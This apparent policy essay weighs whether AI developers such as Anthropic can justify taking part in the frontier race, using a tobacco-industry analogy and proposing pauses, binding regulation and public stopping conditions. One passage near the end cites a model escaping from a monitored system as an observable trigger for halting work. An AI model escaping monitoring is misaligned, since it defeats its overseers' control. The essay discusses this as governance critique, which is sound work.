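On November 30 Anthropic took two small steps on its own. It introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the wait could grow longer. Anthropic also postponed the main training run for its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). *AI* (Parekh, 2026) puts that delay at six weeks or more and notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, several times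 Anthropic's own 14. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. One morning's trading proves little, but it suggests that investors did not regard a short delay as ruinous.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they become inconvenient. Amodei compared outside evaluators at AI companies to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose heavy fines. Evaluators without that backing remind him more of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. He also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's sale of shares.

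The comparison with Arthur Andersen is a fair warning, although METR has already embarrassed Anthropic more than a captured auditor would. The share sale is harder to excuse. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in November, and if it spends that money on more powerful models, it will speed up the race its chief executive wants to slow down.

### Could one tobacco company have used this defense?

If Philip Morris had stopped selling cigarettes in 1955, most of its customers would have switched to Camels or Lucky Strikes. The replacement defense would therefore have excused Philip Morris almost completely. It would have excused each competitor in the same way, leaving nobody to blame for one of the deadliest products ever sold, so it can't be a good defense.

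Some customers would also have quit smoking rather than switch brands. If a company's cigarettes kill 30,000 people a year and a tenth of its customers quit when their brand disappears, closing the company would eventually prevent 3,000 deaths a year. Something similar happened on a small scale in 2014, when the American pharmacy chain CVS stopped selling tobacco. Smokers could still buy cigarettes at other shops, but researchers, some of whom worked for CVS, found that households that had bought cigarettes only at CVS became 38% more likely to stop buying them.

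The tobacco companies planned their campaign of lies together, and competition did not force them into it. Liggett later broke with the other companies and helped hold them accountable, so one company's conduct could make a difference.

A tobacco company might have had a better case if it had made cigarettes less deadly, and some companies claimed they had. In the 1950s Lorillard advertised that the filter in its Kent cigarettes protected smokers' health, but until 1956 that filter contained a dangerous form of asbestos. In the 1970s Liggett developed a cigarette that caused far fewer tumors on the skin of mice, but never sold it. A former research manager testified that the company's lawyers feared selling it would imply that Liggett's other cigarettes were dangerous.

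If Liggett had sold the new cigarette, told the truth about the old ones and supported strict regulation, its managers could have argued that smokers were better off because Liggett existed. No large cigarette company behaved like that while the industry was denying the danger. An AI developer that uses the careful-firm defense is claiming to be that kind of company, and it should have to prove it by what it does.

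### What each developer owes during the race

A company can take part in a race without setting its pace. It can keep methods that speed up AI research to itself, wait to release a more dangerous capability until others already have it, and keep its newest models out of its own research until it has tested them. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a modest example. Amodei says the company has sometimes given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Outsiders can weigh those occasions against METR's estimate of how much the company has sped up.

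Each developer should also try to replace the race with rules that bind everyone, including itself. Supporting regulation in general commits a company to nothing, so the better test is whether it supports a particular bill that would slow its own work. Amodei's November proposals do better on this test than his earlier ones because they include a fixed waiting period. Companies could also make their conditional offers more exact. A developer could tell the government which competitors would have to slow down, by how much, and whose verification it would accept, though antitrust lawyers would have to approve the form. Officials could then see whether the offers matched and, if so, turn them into law.

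A developer should say in advance when it would stop even if nobody else did. Amodei writes that Anthropic believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a serious statement from a chief executive, but Anthropic alone would decide whether its beliefs had changed. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead. The charter left the details to be worked out case by case, and OpenAI is still competing. A more useful condition would be an event that outsiders can observe, such as a model escaping from a monitored system again after the company said it had fixed the problem. The developer should also say who decides whether the event has happened and what must change before work resumes.

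A company can stop briefly on its own and stay in business, as OpenAI has done twice. Altman said that the attack on Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause its own training. News of a second pause came a week after Fortune published *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

The hardest stopping condition for a careful firm concerns its defense that it prevents more risk than it creates. Suppose A's own models create 2 points of risk, while its influence lowers the risk from B and C from 13% to 10%. The total is 12%, compared with 13% without A, so A does more good by staying. If its next model raises its own contribution to 4 points and its influence stays the same, the total becomes 14%, and A should withdraw that model or leave. Nobody can measure these risks precisely, but a company that says it makes the industry safer should publish its estimates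 of the risk it creates and the risk it prevents, and say what evidence would lead it to stop.
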